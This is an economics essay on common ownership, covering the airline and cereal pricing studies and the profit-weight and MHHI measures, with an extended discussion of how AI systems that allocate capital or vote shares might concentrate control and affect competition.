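# AI systems as large investors: what research on common ownership predicts

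## Shared shareholders and capital managed by AI systems

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing companies. A saver whose pension fund owns stock in every large US airline is a common owner of those airlines. The firm that manages the fund is also a common owner, and it matters more because it casts the votes. Economists have asked since the early 1980s whether such owners give rival companies a reason to compete less hard. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, trace the idea to two papers. Rubinstein and Yaari observed in 1983 that two investors who each own one competitor could buy into each other's company and so collect monopoly profits. A year later, Rotemberg reached the same result for investors who end up owning rivals only because they spread their money to reduce risk. Policymakers paid little attention because, before index funds grew,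 few investors held large stakes in several rivals at once.

AI systems have begun to advise on investments, build portfolios and, in a few places, trade without a person approving each decision. If a handful of them directed most capital, each would manage investments in competing companies, much as the largest fund managers do now. Nobody has observed such a market. Research on human fund managers is the closest evidence, and applying it to AI systems requires assumptions about who holds which rights in a share.

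### Two rights in one share

A share gives its owner a cash-flow right, which is a claim on part of the company's profits, and a control right, which is some influence over the company's decisions. Shareholders use the control right mostly by voting, for instance on who sits on the board. Most listed US companies give every share one vote, so an investor with 7% of the shares has a claim on 7% of the profits and can cast 7% of the votes.

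How much control an investor's votes give depends on who holds the rest. Ederer and Tecu raise the case of an investor with 49%, who can lose every vote if a single other holder has the remaining 51% but will probably win them all if thousands of small holders share it. Economists can read cash-flow rights off a share register but have to assume or estimate control rights, and much of the dispute over common ownership comes from that difference.

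In an investment fund, the investors receive the profits, while the manager votes the shares and earns a fee that grows with the assets it manages. Economists who measure common ownership usually ignore this split and treat the manager as though it owned the shares. An AI allocator would add another party. This is an AI system that decides, formally or in practice, where other people's money is invested or how their shares are voted. The investors would still receive the profits and the manager might still hold the legal right to vote, but a system from an outside model provider, whose revenue need not depend on the portfolio, would determine how the manager votes.

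### How three managers came to hold most listed rivals

An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 largest US companies, usually in proportion to each company's size. If two rival soft-drink makers are on the list, every dollar that savers put in buys some of each, without anyone at the fund choosing to own both. A manager with enough index money therefore ends up with a similar percentage of nearly every listed company. Two funds that track the same list earn nearly the same return before fees, which pushes savers toward the cheaper one, and a large fund costs less to run per dollar than a small one.

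In *The Specter of the Giant Three*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, had almost quadrupled their combined stake in S&P 500 companies over two decades. They had also taken the overwhelming majority of new money entering asset management in the most recent decade. Each managed 5% or more of the shares in a vast number of public companies.

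BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have grown a good deal since. In early 2024, BlackRock managed $10.5 trillion, Vanguard $9.3 trillion and State Street $4.3 trillion, according to IR Impact (2025). By September 30, 2026, BlackRock managed $15.49 trillion, up from $13.46 trillion a year earlier (BNN Bloomberg, *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees*, 2026). That total includes bonds and private loans, so it overstates BlackRock's weight as a shareholder. In June 2026, Vanguard's S&P 500 fund became the first exchange-traded fund to pass $1 trillion (Ehsan, *VOO Became the First ETF to Hit $1 Trillion*, 2026). Nearly 40% of that fund is in technology companies, many of them rivals.

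Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* estimates that the Big Three hold roughly 20% of the US stock market. *$15.8 Trillion*, a rougher tally of the firms' regulatory filings for the end of 2025, puts their holdings at $15.8 trillion, or about 25% of the market. According to IR Impact, the three together are the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies.

A stake matters for competition only if the same holder also has one in a rival, and such overlapping stakes have also become much more common. *Varieties and Mechanisms of Common Ownership* (Tzanaki, 2021) cites a European Commission study which found that in 1980 about 10% of US public companies had a shareholder with at least 5% of both the company and a competitor. By 2014 about 60% did. The figure for listed companies active in the European Union was 67% in 2016.

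Index funds do not explain all common ownership. Ederer and Tecu report that Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz added company insiders and other large holders to the usual data on institutions and found that shareholders overlap more within industries than across them. A pure index investor would hold everything evenly. Activist investors, who buy stakes to press for change, often own several companies in one industry. The Big Three's holdings also raise common ownership by more than textbook indexing would.

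### The profit weight

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) set out the framework that economists now use to work out how much a company should value its rival's profits when the two share some owners and the company serves its owners. In this framework, each owner of company A receives some fraction of A's profit and perhaps some fraction of rival B's. Company A weights each owner's income in proportion to that owner's control over A, and picks the conduct that makes the weighted total largest.

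Collecting terms gives A's objective as a number times A's profit plus another number times B's profit. Dividing through by the number on A's own profit leaves

A's profit + k × B's profit,

where k, the profit weight, is

k = (sum over owners of control share in A × cash-flow share in B) ÷ (sum over owners of control share in A × cash-flow share in A).

With no shared owners, k is zero and A maximizes only its own profit. At k = 1, A values a dollar of B's profit as much as a dollar of its own, as it would if the two had merged.

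Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have a different founder who owns 60%, and one fund owns the other 40% of both. If control is proportional to shares, the weight A places on a dollar of B's profit, relative to a dollar of its own, is a fraction. The numerator is the sum, over A's shareholders, of each one's stake in A times their stake in B. A's founder owns nothing in B, so only the fund counts, and the total is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The denominator is the sum of the squared stakes in A, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The weight is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, so A should give up a dollar of its own profit whenever that brings B more than about $3.25.

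In a version of the example without the founders, three funds each hold 7% of both companies, and many tiny holders own the remaining 79%. The funds contribute 3 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0147 to both the numerator and the denominator. The tiny holders contribute almost nothing, because the formula multiplies each holder's control by that holder's cash-flow share, and both are very small. If there are 79,000 of them with 0.001% each, together they add about 0.000008 to the denominator. The weight is therefore about 1, so investors with 21% of the shares lead A to treat B's profit as its own, although the owners of the other 79% may have no stake in B.

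This second result depends almost entirely on ignoring the small holders. If A's managers instead treat the 79% as a single shareholder who owns only A, the bottom of the fraction gains 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.624 and the weight falls from 1 to 0.02, even though the share register is the same. If the small holders are again ignored and the funds' stakes are unchanged, but each company has a founder with 10% and no stake in the rival, the weight is 0.0147/0.0247, or 0.60. Such holders are not rare. In 10% to 20% of the companies in their data, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues found a dominant activist, insider or non-financial investor among the largest shareholders.

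Proportional control may also overstate the weight in the founders' example. A founder with 60% of the votes wins every ordinary ballot. If that founder has all the control and the fund has none, the weight is zero rather than 0.31.

Economists have known about this weakness from the start. O'Brien, who helped to write the formula, begins the list of issues in the debate in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) with the unsettled question of how ownership becomes control. Tzanaki makes the related complaint that theory is clear only at the two extremes. If two rivals have separate owners, each company maximizes its own profit, and if one person owns both, they maximize their combined profit. In between, owners of the same company want different things, and there is no accepted theory of how its managers should average them. Another objection is that managers may have neither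 the incentive nor the information to do what shareholders would want. The formula assumes that shareholders can get around this, for example through pay contracts or votes.

Company A's weight on B's profit can differ from B's weight on A's, and it can exceed 1. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, includes a small example of the asymmetry. Two investors each own half of one producer, and one of them also owns all of a second. Under proportional control, the jointly owned producer puts a weight of 1 on the second producer's profit, while the second puts a weight of one half on the first's. A weight above 1 can arise when a fund holds 10% of A and 20% of B and tiny holders own the rest of both. A's weight on B is then 0.02/0.01 = 2, so A should give up a dollar of its own profit for anything over 50 cents of B's. An AI system that favored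 one of two rivals in its portfolios could produce lopsided weights like these if it also influenced how both companies act.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson computed profit weights for every pair of S&P 500 companies, using the filings of institutions that manage over $100 million. Ederer and Tecu report that the average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most of those pairs do not compete, so the average describes shared ownership of large companies in general. The filings also leave out founders, insiders and other holders who are not institutions, and the 10% founder above shows how much one such holder can matter. A weight of 0.7 does not mean that shared investors own 70% of the companies, since 21% was enough to produce a weight of 1. The upward trend seems more reliable than the level, because the rise remains steep under other assumptions about control.

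### From the weight to a price

How a given weight affects customers depends on the market. In a standard textbook case, two companies each choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers will take the total. Let the price be P = 1 − Q, where Q is the companies' total output, and let production cost nothing.

Company A picks its output q₁ to maximize its own profit plus k times its rival's, which is (1 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + kq₂). Raising q₁ slightly earns the current price on the extra unit but lowers the price on A's own output and on the fraction k of its rival's output that A counts. At the best choice these two effects cancel, so 1 − 2q₁ − (1 + k)q₂ = 0. The companies are alike, so both produce 1/(3 + k), and the price is (1 + k)/(3 + k).

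| Owners of the two rivals | Profit weight | Price | Total output | Joint profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared owner | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Two founders with 60%, one shared fund with 40% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.239 | 0.183 |
| Three shared funds with 7% each, tiny holders with the rest | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Moving from no shared owner to the founders' example raises the price by 19% and reduces consumer surplus by more than twice what the companies gain. At a weight of 1, the two rivals charge the same price a monopolist would.

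Each company in this model sets its own output without communicating with anyone, taking the other's output as given. The price rises only because each company now counts part of the harm it does to the other. Ederer and Tecu stress that the concern does not require collusion. This is one reason it could apply to AI systems, since an allocator would not need to send messages to companies or broker a deal between them. It would still need some way for its portfolio's interests to influence the people who set prices, and the model assumes that this influence exists.

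Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all companies in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. Salop and O'Brien's modified index (MHHI) adds a term for shared ownership, called the MHHI delta. The delta is a sum over every ordered pair of companies. Each pair contributes the product of their market shares and the weight the first company puts on the second's profit. In the founders' example, the delta is 2 × 0.31 × 50 × 50, or about 1,540 points. With a weight of 1, it is 5,000, which raises the total to 10,000, the same as a monopoly.

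The airline price study that set off the modern debate used the MHHI delta. This measure depends on where an analyst draws the boundaries of the market, and it has an economic meaning only in the quantity-setting model of competition worked through here. Many researchers have since gone back to using profit weights alone, which don't require market shares.

The economist José Azar has described diversification, loyal service to shareholders and competition as a trilemma, in which fully achieving any two undermines the third. If AI allocators made diversified portfolios even cheaper and made votes follow owners' financial interests more closely than fund managers do today, they would strengthen the first two and weaken competition. This prediction assumes that AI allocators would use the votes at all.

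### Four degrees of AI involvement

How far this applies to AI systems depends on what people let them do. With *advice*, the system researches or recommends and a person decides. With *approved allocation*, the system proposes a portfolio or trades and a person approves them. With *discretionary allocation*, the system buys and sells within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody reviews the individual decisions. With *voting*, which concerns the control right, the system recommends or decides how to vote the shares, and it can do so even where an index picks every share.

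In September, *Asset managers to expand AI use for decision-making and data collection* (Sanders, 2026) reported a survey of asset managers in which almost all respondents said they used AI in some form, whether for data accuracy, quality control or research. These uses include a lot of clerical work. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes how specialists in quantitative investing want to go further, with agents that help human managers analyze investments, risks and portfolio choices at scale. Households also ask chatbots about their own savings. If the chatbots give them similar answers, this could matter more than anything fund managers do with AI.

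Approved allocation is technically available but much less common. *AI in Asset Management* (2026), guidance from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, acknowledges that AI agents can increasingly do research, build portfolios and trade with limited human intervention. It still describes human oversight as essential because these systems remain vulnerable to data errors, unexpected market conditions and badly specified objectives.

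The best recent numbers on agents come from the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed 100 US executives at asset managers and private equity firms with revenues of at least $1 billion. As Randall (2026), in *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls*, reports, the firms expected to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the following 12 months. Only 19% were scaling agents or coordinating them across several functions, and more than half were still running pilots. Adoption by employees fell from 37% to 22% in a single quarter. (With 100 respondents, some of that drop may be noise.)

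More than a third of the firms reported outright resistance from staff. As causes, 67% named skills gaps, 60% named fears about job security, and 43% named problems of trust and transparency. The state of their data was an obstacle to scaling for 57%. Money does not seem to be the constraint, since just over half said AI would remain a top investment priority even in a recession.

These figures count firms and employees, but do not measure how much money moves on an agent's recommendation or how often the human approver changes that recommendation. If an approver accepts 99 out of 100 proposals, the system is in practice deciding the allocation, yet the firm would look the same in a survey as one whose staff rework every portfolio.

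Discretionary allocation by AI systems exists in only a few places. Angelo Calvello's August 2026 article in Institutional Investor, *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used*, describes the Swiss firm Smart Wealth Asset Management, whose agents forecast prices and choose portfolios without human intervention at the point of decision. The method predates today's language models. The firm's founder, Miró Mitev, wrote a doctoral dissertation on neural networks and capital markets in 2002, and Mitev's team later applied such a system to the pension fund of a large European industrial company, which then licensed it to banks including JPMorgan and Nomura. Calvello is an unpaid adviser to Smart Wealth, so the article's praise deserves less weight than its observation about other firms, which runs against Calvello's own enthusiasm. Most managers who claim to use AI agents,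 Calvello writes, use them to run their operations more efficiently and do not let them make investment decisions.

Some large institutions have gone further in using AI for voting than for discretionary allocation, and JPMorgan's Proxy IQ tool is the best-known case. One reason to watch this closely is that it could raise the profit weight. In the earlier example, two rivals each have a founder who owns 10% and three shared funds that own 7% apiece, which gives a weight of 0.60. If all three funds hand their votes to the same AI system, and it acts as a single owner with 21% of each company, the numerator becomes 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441 and the denominator 0.0541, so the weight rises to 0.82. The price in the quantity-setting market then rises from 0.44 to 0.48, although no shares have changed hands.

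This result has the same weakness as the scattered-holder example, since it also comes from squaring stakes. It also assumes that a shared model would pursue the joint interest of the three portfolios. A system that voted each fund's shares separately, on that fund's instructions, might not have this effect. But the calculation shows that a count of AI-run funds could miss the concentration that matters if separate managers use one model to vote their funds' shares.

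By any measure of money managed, AI systems are nowhere near a dominant share. *Asset management 2026* (Ma, Torbey and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional managers held $151 trillion in assets worldwide at the end of 2025 and an estimated $165.3 trillion in the first half of 2026. BlackRock manages a little over 9% of that. A hypothetical AI system with full discretion over $10 billion would manage 0.006%, and it would have to grow more than 1,500-fold to match BlackRock. The Big Three took two decades to quadruple their stake in large US companies, even with savers steadily moving money to them.

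Ma and colleagues find that index funds remain among the investment industry's largest sources of new equity money, that money keeps leaving traditional actively managed stock funds, and that a relatively small group of firms takes an increasing share of the industry's growth. BlackRock's exchange-traded funds alone took in $134.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI systems therefore seem less likely to gain a large share of the market through the slow growth of new AI-run funds than through adoption by incumbents, which would be faster. If one of the Big Three adopted an AI system, the system would reach trillions of dollars without savers moving their accounts. Much of that money follows an index, so the system would have little to allocate, but it could take over deciding how to vote the shares.

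## Airline ticket prices and shared shareholders

The first test of whether shared owners raise the prices customers pay used US airline tickets. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared fares on thousands of routes and found that fares rose where the airlines' shareholders came to overlap more. The paper had circulated since 2014, and other economists were already challenging its findings before it was published.

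### The same airline on the same route

Airlines suit this question because each route is a small market with public prices. Every quarter, the US Department of Transportation releases a 10% sample of airline tickets. The March 2017 version of *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) used the samples from 2001 through 2014. It treated each pair of US airports as one market and left out pairs with fewer than 20 passengers a day. That gave more than a million observations, each of them one airline's average fare on one route in one quarter. The mean fare across routes was $219 in 2008 dollars.

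To measure ownership, Azar and colleagues used large institutions' quarterly filings and added other holders with at least 5% by hand. They ignored stakes below 0.5%. They counted all of a manager's funds as one shareholder because managers usually vote their funds' shares together. They set each shareholder's control equal to its share of the votes. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held 49.55% of its stock, and all seven were also among the ten largest holders of Southwest. By contrast, Allegiant Air's largest shareholder was an individual with 20.3% who did not appear among the largest holders of any other carrier.

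"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" uses market shares and ownership data to calculate MHHI delta for every route and quarter. MHHI delta is the part of the modified concentration index that comes from shared owners. The average was around 1,400 points in 2001. It fell to about 1,000 in 2006 and 2007, when investors with more concentrated stakes bought into the industry, and reached about 2,500 in 2014. Under the merger guidelines of the time, US authorities presumed that a merger adding more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market would increase market power. The averages are far above that threshold, but the comparison assumes that airlines act on their shareholders' other holdings, which is disputed.

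Comparing expensive routes with cheap ones would not settle that point, since a flight between two hubs can cost more for many reasons. Azar and colleagues asked instead whether an airline's fare on a given route went up when MHHI delta on that route went up. They estimated

log(fare) = β × MHHI delta + γ × HHI + controls + a constant for each airline on each route + a constant for each quarter.

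The route constants remove anything about an airline on a route that stays the same for all 14 years, such as having a hub at one end. The quarter constants remove changes that affect all fares together. Ordinary concentration (HHI) is a separate variable. The controls include the number of nonstop carriers, the presence of Southwest or another low-cost airline, population and income at both ends, and an adjustment for fuel prices, which matter more on long routes.

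With the index on a scale from 0 to 1, β was 0.192 in the simplest regression and 0.149 with all the controls. An increase of 2,000 points is 0.2 on that scale, so the fare rises by about 4% in the simplest regression and 3% with all the controls. Regressions that averaged the airlines on each route gave larger effects. Azar and colleagues estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

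Two findings are evidence against the possibility that investors bought airlines whose fares they expected to rise. Fares followed earlier changes in MHHI delta but had no clear relation to later ones. Passenger numbers also fell as MHHI delta rose, by about 4% at the 2014 average. If investors had expected stronger demand, traffic should have grown along with fares.

### BlackRock buys Barclays Global Investors

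A better test requires a change in ownership unrelated to airlines, and the financial crisis produced one. In March 2009 Barclays, a British bank trying to strengthen its balance sheet, received a $4 billion bid from a private equity firm for its iShares funds. BlackRock then offered $13.5 billion for the whole parent division, Barclays Global Investors, and completed the purchase that December. Airline stocks were a small part of either manager's holdings, so expected fares on particular routes are unlikely to have influenced the deal.

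The purchase changed the ownership of some airlines much more than others. In early 2009, Barclays was the fifth-largest shareholder of AirTran and BlackRock the seventeenth. Together they would have been the second-largest. At American, Barclays had a large stake and BlackRock had none, so combining their stakes changed nothing. Since different airlines fly different routes, some routes were far more exposed to the deal than others.

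Azar and colleagues measured that exposure by calculating each route's MHHI delta just before the announcement, then recalculating it as if the two managers had already merged. The difference averaged 91 points and reached 281 on the most affected route. They then compared fares on the third of routes with the largest difference and the third with the smallest. The gap in fares between the two groups had no trend before the announcement. After the deal closed, fares were higher on the more exposed routes in most quarters.

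To estimate the size of the effect, they used each route's exposure to the deal to predict its later change in MHHI delta, then measured how fares moved with the predicted change. Averaged over the first quarters of 2010 to 2014, β was 0.542, well above the estimate from the ordinary regressions. Multiplying β by the average exposure, 0.0091, gives a fare increase of about half a percent from the deal. Multiplying β by the full level of common ownership gives an increase of 10% to 12%.

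The half percent is more trustworthy than the larger figure, which assumes that the effect of a 91-point change scales proportionally to a change more than 20 times as big. The results are also uneven across years, with an effect reliably different from zero in 2012 and 2014 but not in 2010, 2011 or 2013. Several airline mergers, American's bankruptcy and the recovery from a recession all happened in the same years, so Azar and colleagues had to adjust for each route's exposure to them. The results depend heavily on those adjustments because, for example, Southwest announced that it would buy AirTran only nine months after BlackRock's deal closed.

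### An index with market shares inside it

The most serious objection is that MHHI delta multiplies the profit weights between airlines by the airlines' market shares, which passengers determine as they respond to fares. Anything that changes both fares and shares can therefore make it look as though owners affected prices.

Suppose airlines A, B and C fly the same route. A and B have some of the same shareholders, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's profit. C has separate owners. A large employer opens an office at one end of the route, and traffic grows from 1,000 to 1,500 passengers a week. C's planes are already full, so A and B carry all the new passengers, and fares rise because seats are scarce.

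| Airline | Passengers before | Passengers after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 750 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 200 | 450 | 20% | 30% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 30% | 20% |

MHHI delta rises from 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 20 = 1,000 points to 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 30 = 1,500. Fares have also risen, but nobody has bought or sold stock in any airline. A regression on many routes like this one would attribute the price increase to common ownership, even though the new office caused it. Controlling for ordinary concentration would not help, because B and C have swapped market shares, leaving HHI at 3,800.

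The regression can also understate any effect of shared owners. If C had been the only airline with empty seats, MHHI delta would have fallen while fares rose. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, a defense of the original study by one of its authors, concedes the basic problem that prices feed back into the index, because an airline that cuts its fare gains market share.

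In a July 2017 paper, Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer raised a deeper problem, which would remain even if researchers could remove the feedback. O'Brien had helped develop the index they criticized. When companies have different costs, MHHI does not determine the price. In their example, two companies choose how much to produce, at unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Two different patterns of profit weights both give an MHHI of 6,000, but the price is about 0.462 under one and 0.467 under the other. Some changes in ownership even raise the price while lowering the index. β therefore has no exact meaning in the theory that produced MHHI. However, the prices in the example differ by only about 1%, so the example does not by itself account for a fare difference of 3% to 7%.

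In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) tried to identify which part of MHHI delta accounted for its correlation with fares. They built two placebo versions of the index, a test they describe in a summary, *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022). The version with real market shares and false ownership had a large and significant correlation with fares, while the version with real ownership and false market shares had no significant correlation. They concluded that market shares, not common ownership, explained the original finding.

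Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022), focusing on how Dennis and colleagues had made the false market shares. The critics froze each airline's share at its value in one chosen quarter, but entered zero whenever the airline was not flying the route. If two airlines split a route evenly in that quarter and one later leaves, the other's share stays at 50% even though it now carries every passenger. The placebo index therefore changes whenever an airline enters or leaves.

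This distortion can be large. If three airlines have equal market shares and each puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the others, the placebo index is 3,333 points. When one airline leaves, the index drops to 1,111 because the remaining two keep their frozen shares of one third each. With their true shares of one half, MHHI delta would be 2,500. Losing a competitor usually raises fares on a route, so the placebo tends to fall when fares rise, which could hide a real effect of ownership.

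Azar and colleagues then built a version without this flaw. For each pair of airlines that flew a route in two consecutive quarters, they took the change in profit weight, averaged those changes using the earlier quarter's market shares, and added up the results over time. This measure was almost unrelated to the average market share on a route, while the critics' version had a strong negative relation to it. The corrected measure did predict higher fares. When they used it to isolate the part of MHHI delta that came from ownership, β rose to between 0.235 and 0.331, which means fares were about 5% to 7% higher when MHHI delta was 2,000 points higher.

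This partly answers the critics' test, in which an index with false owners still predicted fares. That result confirms that the original route regressions cannot establish a cause on their own, and Azar and colleagues write that they never claimed they could. They acknowledge that the corrected estimates also have a weakness, because investors may choose which airlines to own partly based on expected fares. The corrected estimates also use the number of airlines on a route to correct ordinary concentration for feedback, but airlines consider fares when they decide which routes to enter.

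### Votes and bankrupt airlines

Dennis and colleagues also questioned how the original study measured control of an airline. The study equates control with voting shares, but shareholders can pressure managers by talking to them or threatening to sell, whether or not they have votes. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that control works in one of these other ways, the correlation with fares was no longer significant. They also found that institutions report inconsistently which of their shares carry votes, perhaps because the reporting instructions are vague.

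Azar and colleagues answered that the official filings, despite their faults, are probably more accurate than data in which every share counts as a voting share. They had earlier measured control by the chance that a shareholder's vote decides an election, and the results were similar. Neither side has direct evidence of who influenced fares, so the disagreement limits how much anyone can learn from the exact size of the estimates.

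At least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied. The original study treated the last known shareholders of a bankrupt airline as though they kept their control and their claim on profits, but in practice creditors largely take over. When Dennis and colleagues removed either the control or the claim on profits from these shareholders, the correlation between common ownership and fares weakened considerably.

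Azar and colleagues replied that rights which pass to creditors do not disappear. Some of those creditors are probably the same financial institutions that held the shares, and setting their control to zero creates large artificial swings in measured ownership. As a simpler remedy, they dropped every quarter in which a major airline was bankrupt. This left 28 of 56 quarters, and the estimates were similar to those from the full period. They found no effect of common ownership among airlines in bankruptcy, as one would expect if shareholders had lost control, although that sample is small and ordinary concentration had no effect there either. Dropping the bankruptcy quarters is a stronger defense than the one on market shares because it needs no assumption about who controls a bankrupt airline.

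### Estimating the whole market at once

Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues had meanwhile rebuilt the data and closely reproduced the original result. In their simplest regression, fares rose by 3.7% for a 2,000-point increase in MHHI delta, compared with 4% in the original. The Investment Company Institute, the trade association for fund managers, paid for the research but, according to the paper, had no input into the analysis. The team then replaced MHHI delta with three different averages of the profit weights on each route, none of which contains market shares. In ordinary regressions, all three were associated with higher fares.

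Investors may favor airlines that are about to do well, so Kennedy and colleagues next used only the changes in ownership that they could link to BlackRock's purchase or to airlines' membership of the Russell 1000, a list of large US companies that index funds track. The estimated effect changed sign, and more common ownership now went with much lower fares. These estimates are hard to believe, because a rise of 0.1 in the average profit weight would cut fares by 15% to 20%. In the first step of the calculation, BlackRock's purchase also goes with less common ownership on the routes it touched, although the original study calculated that it raised MHHI delta on the average route. Kennedy and colleagues treat these regressions as a check on the earlier paper and rely more on a structural model, which describes how travelers and airlines make their choices.

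In that model, travelers choose among the airlines on a route, or stay off planes altogether, according to the fare, the distance and whether the flight is nonstop. Each airline sets the fare that maximizes

own profit + τ × (profit weight × rival's profit, added up over its rivals).

τ (tau) is 1 if airlines give rivals the full weight that the ownership formula implies, and 0 if they ignore their shareholders' other holdings. Outsiders cannot observe an airline's cost per seat on a route, so the researchers infer it by subtracting the model's predicted profit margin from the fare. They then look for the value of τ at which the inferred costs are unrelated to things that should not affect costs, such as how many airlines on the route are in the Russell 1000.

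They fitted the model to 2,017 routes between larger cities from 2011 through 2014, which carried 73% of air travelers. The estimate of τ was −0.45, with a standard error of 0.37, making it statistically indistinguishable from 0 and almost four standard errors below 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 0.3. This is strong evidence against airlines following the formula in full, but it is consistent with them giving rivals about a quarter of the predicted weight.

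This estimate also calls for caution. The model implies that longer flights cost slightly less to operate, which Kennedy and colleagues call an anomaly. The profit margin is the fare minus cost, so an error in the costs could distort τ. American Airlines was also bankrupt in nine of the 16 quarters, and the researchers still counted its old shareholders as owners, as the original study had.

Tecu cites Park and Seo (2019), who built another structural model of the industry and found that common ownership did raise fares. Tecu also points out that all three of Kennedy and colleagues' averages were associated with higher fares, but this was in the ordinary regressions, before the sign reversed. Structural models avoid the circularity of regressing prices on market shares, but they require detailed assumptions about demand and costs, and the two teams made different assumptions and reached opposite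 answers.

### Where the airline evidence stands

*A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023) surveyed research across industries and found no consensus. In the newest papers with the most credible methods, it found relatively little evidence that common ownership reduces competition. Few people on either side are neutral, since two of the review's three authors had also written the airline critique, and the main defenses of the airline study come from its own authors.

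The correlation between shared shareholders and fares is real, since a team of skeptics reproduced it from rebuilt data. Researchers still don't know whether shared ownership causes the higher fares. BlackRock's purchase is the best evidence that it does, and it supports a small effect much better than one of 10% or more. An increase of a few percent or less would be consistent with most of the findings, and nobody has ruled out zero.

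The dispute is heated partly because it could affect policy. Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl had proposed that large investors should hold less than 1% of an industry or own shares in only one company in it, and Dennis and colleagues warned that such limits would make it harder for savers to diversify. But Tecu reports that a later study by Azar and Vives found that the three largest index managers did not drive the increase in fares, possibly because they also own shares in other industries that benefit from cheaper flights.

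This kind of research could miss the effect of AI allocators because ownership filings name the manager that holds the shares and can vote them, not the AI system that manager may use. If seven managers let the same AI system decide their votes, the filings would still list seven shareholders with their old stakes, and MHHI delta would not change. When BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, the filings showed two shareholders becoming one, so economists could calculate how much each route was exposed. A shared model might combine votes in a similar way if it pursued the managers' joint interest, but the filings would not show the change. If the managers all adopted it at about the same time and fares rose across the country, the constant for each quarter would absorb most of the increase. To find the effect, researchers would need data from outside the filings on which managers rely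 on which model for their votes.

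## Breakfast cereal and the wider economy

The airline studies are consistent with common ownership raising fares by a few percent or having no effect. Breakfast cereal allows a clearer test because the four companies that sell about 85% of it in the US have very different owners. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) uses those differences to test whether cereal prices follow the profit-weight formula.

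In 2016 the W.K. Kellogg Foundation owned almost 20% of Kellogg's and the Gund family nearly 8%. Neither was a leading owner of the rivals, so the formula gives Kellogg's a weight of only about 0.08 to 0.20 on a rival's profit. General Mills, whose three largest holders were BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, has a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 on the profits of Quaker Oats and Post. Quaker belongs to PepsiCo, which has many small shareholders, and Quaker's weight on the profits of General Mills or Post sometimes exceeds 1. Post changed hands in 2008 and became an independent company in 2012, and its weights rose and fell as a result. If managers follow the formula, the companies' prices should reflect these differences.

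### Working back from prices to costs

As Kennedy and colleagues did for airlines, Backus and colleagues inferred cereal companies' costs from their prices and checked whether those costs were plausible. They first estimated demand, using checkout records from 1,590 supermarkets in six metropolitan areas between 2007 and 2016 and data on individual households' shopping. For the median cereal, a 1% price increase reduces sales by about 2.7%. When General Mills raises a price, about a third of the customers it loses buy no cereal at all, and just under a fifth switch to Kellogg's. If General Mills gave weight to Kellogg's profit, it would not count the sales that moved to Kellogg's as entirely lost.

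Given how customers respond to prices, each theory of company behavior implies a different profit margin, and so a different cost, for every cereal in every store. Suppose a box sells for $4.00 in one store and $4.20 in another, where shoppers have higher incomes. If the manufacturer cares only about its own profit, the demand estimates might imply margins of $1.50 and $1.70, so the box costs $2.50 to make in both cases. If the manufacturer also counts its rivals' profits, the margins might be $1.80 and $2.10, so the box costs $2.20 to make for the first store and $2.10 for the second. The second theory therefore requires the same box to cost less to make when it is sold in the richer neighborhood.

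Backus and colleagues tested the theories using local incomes, the share of households with children, the similarity of competing cereals, and the prices of ingredients that a cereal doesn't contain. The price of rice, for example, should have no effect on the cost of making corn flakes. They calculated a score for each pair of theories. In comparisons with the theory that companies maximize only their own profit, a score below −1.96 favors that theory. Common ownership scored between −4.9 and −6.0, depending on which variables they used. They also rejected the theories that the four companies price like a single monopolist and that they sell at cost.

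This result depends on a flexible machine-learning method. When Backus and colleagues allowed only straight-line relationships, some of the scores against common ownership fell close to zero. They argue that margins respond to these variables in curved ways, which is reasonable because all four sets of variables agree once the method allows for curves. They also had to assume that manufacturers set store prices. If supermarkets add their own margin, that should bias the test toward common ownership, so this assumption is unlikely to explain the rejection.

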